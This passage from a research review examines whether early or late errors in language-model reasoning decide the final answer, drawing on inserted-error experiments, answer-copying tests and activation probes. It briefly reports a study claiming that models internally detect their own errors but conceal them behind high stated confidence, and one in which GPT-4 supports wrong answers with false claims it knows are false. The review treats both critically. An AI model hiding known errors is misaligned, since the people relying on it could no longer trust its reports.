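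The drop of at most 11.4 points is compatible with the observed gap of 40 because the two figures have different baselines. The observed gap compares wrong starts with right ones, while LaBoR compares a wrong start with the start the model would have made by itself, which on hard problems is often wrong too. In the LaBoR pipeline, 495 of the 667 first steps, or 74%, did not lead directly to the right answer. If a wrong start itself lowers the chance of success by 40 points and a model starts wrong 74% of the time anyway, forcing a wrong start makes a difference in only the other 26% of runs, so accuracy falls by 0.26 × 40, or about 10 points.

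The close match is partly luck. The 74% comes from one fairly weak model, and stronger models presumably start better. The filtering also kept only starts that two models had failed to recover from, so the drop should be larger than for a typical bad start. Still, the calculation shows that a small drop on LaBoR doesn't rule out a strong effect of the first step. The same reasoning explains why the drops were so large with the altered write-ups, where the control runs began with a nearly complete correct solution.

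### Using the first step to save computation

The first step may predict the final result well enough to be useful, even if it doesn't cause that result. A common way to improve accuracy is to run a model many times and take the most frequent answer. Liao and colleagues generated only the first 512 tokens of 64 runs, scored them with a reward model (a separate model trained to rate reasoning), and continued the best 16. Across four reasoning models and four benchmarks, this used 28% to 29% of the tokens needed for 64 full runs. Average accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +1.1 percentage points.

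Starts of only 256 tokens worked less well, probably because they gave the reward model too little text to judge. The scoring accounts for only part of the saving of about 70% in computation. Majority votes tend to gain little from additional runs after a certain point, so running the model fewer times would save some of the computation with little loss of accuracy.

Earlier work inserted good first steps instead of bad ones. *First-Step Advantage* (Jain, Miller and colleagues, 2025; first version 2023) used a larger model to guide smaller ones in starting a problem, which raised the accuracy of 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K by up to 24 percentage points. In a second method, QuestCoT, the small model first generates a question about how to start. This method needs no guidance from a larger model, but its gains were smaller, at most 6 points on GSM8K and 9 on SVAMP, another set of word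 problems.

These gains suggest that small models can often finish problems that they can't start. However, a correct first step from a stronger model also solves part of the problem, as would a correct step anywhere else. QuestCoT gives the small model no new information, so its smaller gains are probably a better guide to how much a bad start hurts performance.

### The case for late steps

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, reached the opposite conclusion. They inserted one error at a chosen step in correct solutions to GSM8K problems. A numeric error changed a number slightly, and a symbolic error replaced an operator with its inverse, such as plus with minus. Qwen2.5-7B then continued the solution from that point.

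| Inserted error | Step | Accuracy without error | Accuracy with error | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 2 of 4 | 95.8% | 81.1% | 14.6 |
| Numeric | 3 of 4 | 95.8% | 66.2% | 29.6 |
| Numeric | 4 of 4 | 95.8% | 44.1% | 51.7 |
| Symbolic | 2 of 2 | 98.9% | 54.9% | 44.0 |
| Symbolic | 2 of 3 | 96.2% | 78.3% | 17.9 |
| Symbolic | 3 of 3 | 96.2% | 39.4% | 56.8 |

Zhang and colleagues call this pattern late-stage fragility. They attribute it to the model becoming committed to its line of reasoning and losing the ability to correct itself, but the pattern could arise without any such change. For numeric errors, the drop roughly halves with each additional step the model has left, from 51.7 to 29.6 to 14.6. A constant recovery rate of a little under one half per step would produce nearly the same figures.

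A bigger problem is that the paper's appendix reports different results for what appears to be the same experiment. There, numeric errors at steps 2, 3 and 4 lower accuracy by 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points. By those figures, the position of a numeric error hardly matters, although symbolic errors still do more harm when they come later. The tables also include no errors at step 1, where the rival theory predicts the most damage.

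The researchers built a correction method, ASCoT, on this result. It shortens a solution and gives each remaining step a risk score,

R = I(k) × (1 − Q)

where Q is the estimated quality of the step and I(k) is a weight that grows exponentially with the step's position k. The method rewrites steps whose score is too high. With Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, it reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 84.3% when all positions had equal weight. This seems to support checking late steps more carefully. But the unmodified model solved 86.2%, so the full method gained only 0.7 points, and the version with equal weights did worse than the unmodified model. Shortening the solutions without correcting them gave 82.5%, so the correction mostly made up for what the shortening had cost.

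### Position and difficulty

A larger experiment found that early errors do more harm than later ones. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, edited correct chains of thought a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after the edit, and had the model continue. Some edits changed a number or an operator. Others confidently asserted a wrong option, ruled out the right one, or added a misleading analogy. The main experiment covered 21,238 continuations by Gemma 2 9B on GSM8K, MMLU exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

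The model followed the error to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases after an early edit, 27.4% after a middle one and 22.5% after a late one. Each chain could receive edits at all three points, so differences between problems should roughly cancel out. This decline fits the alternative account, in which early errors are harder to repair, perhaps because a model interrupted late already has several correct steps to rely on. The two-state model with steady recovery can't produce this pattern.

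The result doesn't directly contradict the largest effects that Zhang and colleagues found, because Jia and Mu never edited the last step. Harm could fall through most of a run and then jump at the end, where the error is the answer itself. The results still conflict in the middle of the run, where Zhang and colleagues' main figures rise between step 2 and step 3 of 4. The results also differ on how harmful such errors are on GSM8K, where Gemma followed only 3.9% of the numeric and operator errors, far fewer than Qwen's drops of 15 to 30 points would suggest. The different models and methods of resuming the chain may explain this, but nobody has tested them side by side.

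The difficulty of the problem mattered more than the position of the error. The model followed the error in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, and its error rates without edits rose in the same order. Among the 29 MMLU subjects, the share ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Jia and Mu suggest that the model can solve an easy problem without its written reasoning, so an error in that reasoning has little effect. On a hard problem, they suggest, the model needs the written steps and follows them even when they are wrong.

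Since the kinds of edit also differed between the datasets, the researchers ran a further comparison on easy and hard arithmetic.

| Edit | GSM8K | Hard multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of edit did more harm on the harder task, though by very different amounts. In a statistical model of all the results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that difficulty and the kind of edit together explained. The model did not include the position of the edit, so this figure can't be used to compare difficulty with position. The raw rates allow a fairer comparison. They differ by 11 points between early and late edits and by 37 points between the easiest and hardest datasets.

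Some of the measured effect of difficulty comes from the automatic scoring. Two people read a random sample of the continuations and judged that the model had followed the error in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. Their figures were 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K, so the order of the benchmarks stayed the same but the differences between them shrank.

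Llama 3.1 8B was also more likely to follow errors on the harder datasets. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed errors much less often, in 16.8% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard compared with Llama's 65.5%. However, the edits were in the solution the distilled model writes after it has finished thinking, so it could have recovered the right result from its earlier thinking if that remained in its context.

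### Copying the last stated answer

The jump at the last step could also arise because the model copies a final line such as "The answer is 29", which it could do without having lost any ability to correct itself. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this by removing the answer line from GSM8K solutions while leaving the calculations intact. Garcia then put errors into the first, middle or last third of each solution and asked the model for the answer. A separate set of 60 artificial problems never had an answer line, and their first steps extracted quantities that all the later steps needed.

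| Solutions | Model | No errors | Errors in first third | Errors in middle third | Errors in last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | 97.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K without answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | 96.0% | 94.3% | 89.7% | 92.0% |
| Artificial, no answer line | Phi-3-mini | 80.0% | 3.3% | 71.7% | 70.0% |

Removing one line shrank the effect of late errors from 76 points to 4. In the artificial problems, early errors were by far the most harmful. The same procedure can therefore make either early or late steps look decisive, depending on where the solution contains the information the model needs.

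Unlike the earlier methods, Garcia's shows the model the whole solution, including the correct steps after an early error, so the model can read the right intermediate results there. This makes early errors look harmless on GSM8K and provides little evidence about whether a model would recover if it had to write those later steps itself.

A more direct test changed only the stated answer and left all the calculations correct. Qwen 2.5-7B then gave the wrong answer every time, although it solved 99% of the problems when the stated answer was correct. Larger models copied the wrong answer less often. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so 1% of the time. In another version of the test, Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it appeared at the end of the solution, but 2% of the time when the same answer appeared before the question.

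Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, found the same behaviour in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and showed that they can copy a number instead of calculating it. When Liu gave Qwen2.5-1.5B correct intermediate steps followed by a wrong final number, it answered 7.6% of the problems correctly. When Liu cut the solution off before the final number, it answered 39.9% correctly. The model could finish many of the calculations, which usually needed only one more operation, but didn't when there was a number to copy.

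The wording around the number strongly affected how often Qwen copied it. Qwen copied a wrong number 89% of the time after "the answer is", 45% when the number stood alone, and 21% after "Note:". In a similar test with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, copying fell to between about 5% and 32%, far below Garcia's figures for models of that size. The format of the test must therefore matter a great deal.

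Copying the last number in a worked solution is itself a shortcut, since that number is usually the answer. Models do this at the end of a run, which complicates the claim that they rely on shortcuts mainly at the beginning. Copying also weakens evidence on both sides of the dispute. The last step of a GSM8K solution normally contains the answer, so part of the 51.7-point drop that Zhang and colleagues found at that step is probably due to copying. The altered write-ups that Liao and colleagues placed at the start of a run also ended in a wrong result, so copying may have inflated their estimate of how much harm a bad first step does.

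Garcia also interrupted models while they were writing their own solutions. Qwen 2.5-3B could correctly answer 2% of GSM8K problems after one step, 27% after three steps, and 56% when it finished. The first sentence of such a solution therefore doesn't determine the answer. The first steps in Liao and colleagues' study often did, but they were typically over a thousand tokens long and could contain an entire attempt at the problem.

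### Recovery in reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length recover from most inserted errors, at least on problems they can normally solve. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They edited each model's own reasoning 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, deleted everything after the edit, and sampled eight continuations. The seven kinds of edit included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia, and the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations were correct.

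Most models scored close to perfect in mathematics, science and logic after most edits. The smallest model recovered least often. Earlier edits tended to do more harm, as in Jia and Mu's experiment, but the effect was small because the models rarely failed, wherever the edit was made. In a further test, the two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps were inserted, with some of the models' own reasoning between one wrong step and the next.

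The selection of problems probably explains much of the difference between this result and LaBoR, where a single bad start lowered the accuracy of most models. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, while the best model on LaBoR solved fewer than half. LaBoR also excluded every start from which either of two models had recovered. We would expect both results if models follow errors mainly on problems near the limit of their ability, as Jia and Mu found.

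Recovery often began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait, that's not quite right". In unedited reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. But when another model paraphrased the reasoning so far without changing its content, the share in the continuation fell to about 8%. The paraphrased text also contained less doubt than the original. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including the insertion of false facts.

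Runs that ended correctly contained slightly more doubt, but that could be because better models both doubt more and solve more problems. To test whether doubt causes recovery, the researchers added the word "Wait" after each edit in the logic problems. This raised the share of problems with robust answers by 20.5 percentage points when the edit had started an unrelated topic early in the run, but by less than 1 point when the edit had inserted a wrong step, wherever the step appeared. There was little room for improvement after a wrong step, but the result suggests that forced doubt mostly helps a model return to the subject.

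The ability of the model that continues the run matters much more. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model continued its own edited reasoning, it gave robust answers to 65.3% of the problems. When QwQ-32B continued the small model's reasoning, it did so for 97.1%. When the small model took over from QwQ-32B, the figure was 67.1%, so a good start by a stronger model hardly helped it. This seems to conflict with the large gains reported in *First-Step Advantage*, though the edit here came 30% of the way through the reasoning and the small model could already solve all of these problems.

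Recovery also takes extra computation. A false fact made the continuation 10% to 22% longer in most of the models, and irrelevant text often more than doubled its length. An error can therefore raise the bill for someone who pays by the token, even when the final answer is right.

### Kinds of error and size of model

The chance of recovery also depends on what is wrong with the step. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial GSM8K solutions and changed the last step shown. They inserted a false calculation, converted a correct result into other units, added a false claim about what the problem's author thinks, or left out steps and asked for the answer straight away. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points, with a minus sign where accuracy rose.

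| Model | False calculation | Changed units | False claim by author | Missing steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 58 | 33 | 7 | 15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56 | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 7 | 17 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25 | 20 | −2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Average of all 13 models | 18 | 9 | 3 | 2 |

False calculations caused the most errors, almost all of them in small models. In one problem, the inserted step gave 42 + 14 as 54, and GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27. In another, Gemini 3 Flash described a similar error as a typo and recalculated. The results for unit errors are less clear because some questions didn't specify the unit for the answer.

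Because the changed step was always the last one shown, this experiment can't compare early errors with late ones. It does show that results from small models go out of date quickly. An arithmetic slip that ruins more than half of a 3-billion-parameter model's answers has little or no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. There is less evidence on whether strong models recover from errors in their own thinking, rather than errors in a partial solution in the prompt. Liao and colleagues point out that the companies that run closed models generally don't let outsiders write into that thinking.

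### Inserted errors and shortcut errors

Most errors inserted in these experiments differ from those a shortcut would produce. Changing 9 × 4 = 36 to 9 × 4 = 15 creates a mistake that the model would hardly ever make and can detect by repeating the multiplication. In a shortcut error such as "Bob has 12 + 5 = 17 pens", the arithmetic is correct, so the model can find the mistake only by going back to the problem. Symbolic errors, which swap one operator for another, are the most similar to shortcut errors.

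An inserted error also has no cause in the problem, whereas the cue that led to a shortcut error is still there and can mislead the model again when it checks its work. Recovery rates measured with arbitrary errors therefore probably overestimate how often models recover from shortcut errors. Using problems that the model has just solved correctly adds to this bias, because the wording of those problems is unlikely to mislead it.

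LaBoR avoids some of these difficulties because a model wrote its bad starts. In one of the two examples that Liao and colleagues annotated, the model subtracts two lengths in a geometry problem instead of adding them, which is the same kind of mistake as in the pens problem. But nobody has established what led the model to subtract, or how many of the other 52 starts involve a shortcut. A more direct experiment would insert the same wrong step, such as "Bob has 12 + 5 = 17 pens", into two versions of a problem, one with the misleading keyword and one without. If models recovered less often with the keyword, the cue would be contributing to lock-in as well as to the first mistake.

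## Observations of unedited runs

Experiments with planted cues and inserted errors show what can make a run fail. To learn how runs usually fail, researchers also study unaltered runs, which contain the models' own mistakes, including any shortcuts they took. However, researchers do not control which of these runs go wrong, so differences in difficulty between problems can distort comparisons between runs.

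### Snowballing false claims

An early study of this kind, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5 Turbo) 1,500 yes-or-no questions. Each question was about whether a number was prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, or whether a series of flights connected two cities. GPT-4 began its answer with "Yes" or "No" 95.7% of the time and ChatGPT 98.4%, although a transformer probably can't work out such answers in the single pass that produces the first word. GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT 39.9%.

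The models then supported their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677, but when asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 was not a factor. In a new conversation, GPT-4 identified 87% of the false claims from its own explanations as false, and ChatGPT identified 67% of its own. Zhang and colleagues used the term "hallucination snowballing" for this pattern, in which a model commits to an early mistake and then makes others that it would otherwise avoid.

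This looks like lock-in, since the models often had the knowledge to catch the error and didn't use it. The detection rates may be somewhat too high, because the right reply to each check in the published examples is "no", and a general tendency to answer "no" would look like skill at detecting errors. The first step was also the answer, which left little to decide in the rest of the response.

Asking the models to think step by step removed most of the errors. They solved all the senator questions, and their error rates fell to at most 10% on prime numbers and 30% on flights. But in about 95% of the cases that GPT-4 still got wrong, its reasoning contained a false claim that it could identify as false when shown it separately. Current reasoning models reason before answering by default, so the original figures are mainly of historical interest. For these models, the important question is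 how mistakes develop within the reasoning.

### Where the first error falls

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the first mistake in runs on competition mathematics by a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They split each run at blank lines and had Gemini 3 Pro judge every segment, with human checks. A segment counted as invalid if it introduced an error that prevented the model from reaching the right answer. They called a change from a valid segment to an invalid one a failure onset.

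More than 85% of the onsets fell in the first 30% of the run. In 43.5% of the runs, only one segment was invalid. The model usually continued with reasoning consistent with its mistake, like the second and third steps in the problem about Ann's pens. Wrong runs were much longer than correct ones, and most of the extra length came after the onset.

That growth makes the 85% figure hard to interpret. A mistake in the 12th segment falls 50% of the way through a run that ends after 24 segments, but only 20% of the way through if the model keeps working with the wrong result until segment 60. Errors can therefore look early because they make runs longer. Measuring an error's position in segments from the start, and comparing it with the length of correct runs on the same problems, would avoid this.

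The definition of an invalid segment also covers only errors that lock in. An error that the model later repaired did not prevent the right answer, so it doesn't count. The labels therefore show where persistent errors began, but not how often early errors persist.

To test whether the failures were avoidable, Zhu and colleagues went back to the last valid segment of each failed run and sampled several new continuations. In just over 20% of the failed runs, at least one continuation reached the right answer, and more samples would presumably have rescued more runs. In the rest, every continuation failed even though it started before the labelled error, perhaps because the problems were too hard for such a small model.

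Labels of this kind may also mark the wrong step. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) warns that the first visible inconsistency can come later than the mistake that caused it. A checker might notice that 29 pens is too many but miss that the error began at "12 + 5". Some errors may therefore happen even earlier than the labels suggest.

Evidence from other collections of failed runs is more mixed. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) classified 2,847 failed runs from 12 models on 8 tasks. In 35%, the model lost track of one element's position, and the error spread through later steps. In 11%, the model got stuck in a loop. The sample gave equal weight to short and long problems, so these percentages don't show how common each failure is in ordinary use.

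*AbductionBench* (2026) tests reasoning from evidence to the best explanation. Across eight models, wrong runs contained more unresolved contradictions than right runs from the first steps, before the model had settled on a hypothesis. Around the middle, wrong runs also contained more uncertainty and backtracking, so backtracking alone is not a sign of recovery. The paper compared right and wrong runs within each dataset, but not on the same problem.

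### Trees of dependent errors

Only some errors lead to further errors. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE* (short for "forest of errors"), tried to record which errors led to which. A strong language model first marked all the errors in a run. For each error, a model was then prompted to go back through the earlier ones, starting with the nearest, and score from 1 to 5 how directly each had caused it. The first to score at least 4 became the parent. An error without a parent became the root of a new tree. For 94% of 500 error pairs, the automatic scores agreed with the median score of four experts on whether the two errors were linked.

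When the researchers corrected only an error further down a tree, the errors above it kept producing new ones. Correcting the root error slowed the tree's growth considerably, even after the tree had formed. This supports the idea that one early mistake can cause many later ones. But the experiment measured the tree's growth, and fewer errors do not necessarily mean a better final answer.

The counts suggest that many errors were harmless. Qwen3-8B's first solutions to 2025 AIME problems averaged 6.9 trees with 7.1 errors each, or roughly 49 errors per solution, yet the model solved about 61% of the problems. On GSM8K, where it solved about 94%, the averages imply more than two errors per first solution. If these averages include successful runs, either the model recovered from most of its errors or the annotator marked many trivial ones.

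Jiang and colleagues also compared a model's first solution with the alternatives it wrote later in the same run. Their table leaves out cases where both were right and gives the shares of the rest. From these shares, we can calculate that a wrong first solution led to a right final answer in 5% to 8% of cases on the AIME problems and in 1% to 4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Recovery from a complete wrong solution seems rare, although a model that can't solve a problem will fail at every attempt.

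According to the same table, later solutions turned a right answer into a wrong one more often than they corrected a wrong one. The paper's title calls the first solution the best. If the table's shares are right, stopping Qwen3-8B after its first solution should raise its accuracy on the AIME problems by about 4 percentage points. When the researchers stopped it early, accuracy rose only from 61.1% to 61.3%, so later solutions did much less harm than the table implies. Early stopping did save nearly half the tokens.

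A further test suggests that early errors become harder to repair as a run goes on. The researchers chose errors from the first 20% of a run and inserted a prompt that pointed out the mistake. Qwen3-8B properly corrected the error 67.1% of the time during the first solution, but only about 5% of the time during later ones. In those later solutions, it usually changed the wording and carried on with the wrong result, or changed nothing. In the two-state model, this means the recovery rate r falls during the run. As explained earlier, a falling r helps early errors persist but can't on its own make them worse than late ones.

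### A signal in the first step

Signs of an error may appear in a model's activations before they appear in its text. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether a run would end in a wrong answer. With Qwen2.5-3B, a probe applied to the end of the reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.953 on 200 new mathematics problems. In a smaller test of 89 runs, a probe applied only to the end of the first step reached 0.787, almost as high as the 0.800 from the full run. A classifier given only the words of the first step reached 0.590.

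The models' stated confidence was little help in telling correct runs from wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their correct runs 4.87 on average and their wrong runs 4.55. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its errors internally but conceals them. This goes further than the evidence, because the hidden state after the first step also contains information about the problem, while the text classifier received only the model's own words. A probe that had only learned to recognise hard problems would show the same advantage over the classifier.

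Models also varied in when the probe's scores for right and wrong runs differed most. In Qwen2.5-3B, the difference was largest at the first step. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it grew from 0.11 to 0.38 as the run continued. For a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first-step AUROC was 0.686.

If the signal caused the errors, changing it should improve the answers. The researchers tried four ways of using it:

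- **Steering.** They subtracted the probe's error direction from the activations while the model reasoned. Accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points, and the strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points.
- **Choosing among runs.** They generated 12 runs per problem and chose the one with the lowest error score. For the smaller model, this gave 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote.
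- **Self-correction.** They asked the model to revise its work. Revising every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points, and even revising only the answers known to be wrong raised it by just 1 point.
- **Patching.** They copied activations from a correct run into a new run on the same problem. Full replacement lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal mix of old and new activations lowered it to zero.

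Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal. The first three tests fit this interpretation. The patching test is less informative because it made the output incoherent, so it can't show whether the error signal is causal. In one variant, subtracting the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. The larger model's percentages in that test are all multiples of one fifteenth, so it probably solved two more problems out of 15. That gain is too small to count as a success, but it makes the statement that every intervention failed a little too strong.

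### Paths that part late

Sun, Dong and colleagues (ACL 2026) found in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* that correct and wrong runs look alike at first and separate near the end. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve GSM8K problems in numbered steps and recorded its activations just before each step. Between the first and second steps, the activations moved an average of 170.1 in correct runs and 169.8 in wrong ones. Between the last step and the answer, the averages were 115.0 and 101.6.

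Classifiers showed the same pattern. Those using activations from the late steps predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.83 across layers and 0.87 at the best layer. Those using activations from the early steps averaged about 0.63, no better than the 0.65 achieved using the number of steps alone.

The conflict with the first-step probe is smaller than it looks. Yuan and colleagues report 0.787 with a 95% interval of 0.634 to 0.840, and the lower end is close to the 0.63 found here. The models and problems also differ, and GSM8K is much easier than the competition-style problems on which the first-step probe worked.

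Late divergence doesn't show that the errors happened late. In the two-state model, whether a run is currently wrong predicts its final answer better as the run nears its end, so even a perfect detector of current errors would predict that answer more accurately at later steps. The last step also usually contains the result, so a late classifier may be checking a finished calculation instead of predicting the outcome.

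### The difficulty objection

All these comparisons mix runs on different problems. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) argues that this mixing can explain most of the early signal. A probe can score well by detecting that a problem is hard, even if it detects nothing about how the current run is going.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A model attempts an easy problem and a hard problem 100 times each. A suspected shortcut feature fires early in 20 of the easy runs and 80 of the hard runs, but does not influence the answer.

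| Problem | Runs with early firing | Of these, wrong | Runs without early firing | Of these, wrong | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 8 (10%) | 0 points |
| Hard | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) | 0 points |
| Both together | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 20 (20%) | 30 points |

On each problem, the error rate is the same with and without early firing. Combining the runs from all problems produces an error gap of 30 percentage points, because most runs with early firing are attempts at the hard problem.

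AUROC has the same weakness. It compares pairs of runs, one right and one wrong, and Bulut separates the pairs that share a problem from those that don't:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems)

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both runs attempt the same problem. In the invented example, λ is 0.363, the AUROC within problems is 0.5, and the AUROC between problems is 0.759. The pooled AUROC is 0.665, although the feature predicts no better than chance within either problem. In studies with one run per problem, such as the one by Sun and colleagues, λ is zero, so the result depends entirely on comparisons between different problems.

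Bulut tested how well problem difficulty alone predicts a run's result, using 192,315 runs of DeepSeek-R1 on 91,573 problems. Each run's result was predicted from the model's other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt. The predictions reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the run's own text or activations. Published probes typically score between 0.79 and 0.95.

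The most direct test used a public collection of 256 runs on each of 128 mathematics problems, all from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Bulut rebuilt an earlier probe by Joey David that reads the first four tokens of a run. Across problems, the rebuilt probe reached an AUROC of 0.849, close to the 0.84 David reported. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong runs for a within-problem comparison, it scored 0.496, no better than guessing. The within-problem score also stayed at chance at nine later points, up to token 512.

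The pooled score also fell quickly, to 0.586 by token 16 and about 0.55 from token 32. The activations at the start of a run seem to contain information about the problem that fades as the model writes. This would explain why a probe can perform well after four tokens, when the model has hardly begun to reason.

A probe that learns from differences between problems might miss a signal within each problem. Bulut therefore also trained a probe after subtracting each problem's average activations. It was still at chance after four tokens but reached 0.556 after 32. Probes trained separately on each problem found a strong early signal in 3 of the 22 problems. In two of these, the failed runs were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered with almost no reasoning. The three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures.

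The objection is strong but doesn't cover every case. The collection contains only mathematics, and Bulut recomputed the activations with a compressed copy of the model that predicted the same next token as the original about 91% of the time. A separate test with two small models found no reliable gain from early activations over a baseline that included facts about the problem, but the interval didn't rule out a moderate effect.

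Yuan and colleagues compared runs on the same problem. In their main comparison of four models, wrong runs had higher error scores than correct ones, though the difference was small for the 14-billion-parameter model. They found no reliable difference in the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. But this test used the full runs, so it doesn't resolve the objection to the first-step result. The same objection applies to the gap that Liao and colleagues found after a wrong first step.

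### Signals that remain on the same problem

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that passes each token through its 48 layers four times. The model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown given some facts and rules. A probe read the first 48 tokens of each response in which a detector found no stated answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's stated confidence.

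Much of this advantage disappeared when the comparison accounted for question difficulty. On 1,164 new questions, a baseline that used the model's confidence and simple facts about the question, such as proof length, scored 0.681, and the probe scored 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the interval around the improvement just included zero.

When Kirin compared a right and a wrong response to the same question, however, the probe gave the right one a better score in 74% of 73 pairs. Difficulty can't explain this result, since both responses answered the same question. The probe mostly detected runs that would answer early and be wrong. In a larger set of 237 pairs, it gave the right response a better score 76% of the time when the wrong response answered first, and 52% of the time otherwise. Some of the failures that Bulut detected early were also runs in which the model answered too soon.

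A model that rushes to an answer may well be using a shortcut, so this is the closest the probe studies come to showing shortcut features firing early in ordinary runs. But a simple classifier that read the same 48 tokens as text did as well as the probe, so the text alone could explain the signal. The evidence is also narrow, since the probe ranked only 53% of pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% on a second version of the model, both of which are compatible with chance.

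### The last chance to recover

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, separated difficult problems from failed runs in another way. They took wrong runs by the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems and sampled 8 or 16 continuations from about every second step. They called a failure a capability gap if almost no continuation succeeded even from the beginning, and a near miss if success remained possible to the end. In the remaining cases, the run could succeed at first but lost its last realistic chance at some step.

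Capability gaps were the most common type of failure. Fewer than half of the wrong runs had a realistic chance of success at the start, so in most of them no first mistake turned a promising run into a hopeless one.

In runs where the model lost its chance of success partway, it did so late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. This could be consistent with the finding of Zhu and colleagues that 85% of failures begin in the first 30%, because a model can make its first mistake early and still be able to correct it for much of the run.

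The method also tends to place the loss late. A run counts as recoverable as long as more than 10% of the continuations succeed at the current step or any later step the researchers tested, so one success in eight is enough. Suppose the true chance of success is 3%, and the researchers test ten later steps with eight continuations each. The chance of seeing at least one success is then 1 − 0.97^80, or 91%. Using 16 continuations at some steps reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Most runs also had a low chance of success just before the step where the method places the loss, so much of the damage may have happened earlier.

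The probe results are a weak reply to the difficulty objection. A probe for final correctness reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 or 0.78 for a classifier that used simple features of the text. No single probe located the decisive step better than a rule that always guessed a fixed fraction of the run's length, though one average of five probes did slightly better. In the larger model, predicted correctness was lower at the decisive step than at nearby steps of the same run. Difficulty can't explain this drop, because the comparison is within a single run. The drop suggests that activations contain some information about a run's progress, but too little to find the decisive step reliably.

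### When models settle on an answer

A model may settle on its answer long before it stops writing. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut runs after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence the most, which they call the commitment boundary. In the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so confidence usually jumped at one sentence instead of growing steadily.

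The position of the jump depended mostly on the model. Gemma 4 often settled on an answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, while gpt-oss took 43% to 68%. The later reasoning often still included doubts and rechecks, but the answer rarely changed.

To test whether the later text still mattered, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss's solutions to competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer 95% of the time. When they gave it only the text up to the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers there, it kept its answer 61% of the time. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 72% and 27%. The earlier text matters more, although the comparison favours this result because the model still had the intact first part when the later numbers were changed. The drop to 72% shows that the later text also has some effect.

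A model that settles on an answer early may still be correct, since a model that solves a problem quickly should settle quickly. Scalena and colleagues located the boundary without regard to whether the answer was correct, and they left out runs where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. The boundary therefore can't show how often early commitment leads to error.

Before the boundary, gpt-oss often favored another answer with some confidence and then dropped it. Runs on the same problem tended to produce the same temporary answers, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. This overlap could come from a misleading cue in the problem or from an ordinary intermediate result that every solution requires. Labelling the temporary answers as right, wrong or unfinished would make the data much more useful for studying recovery.

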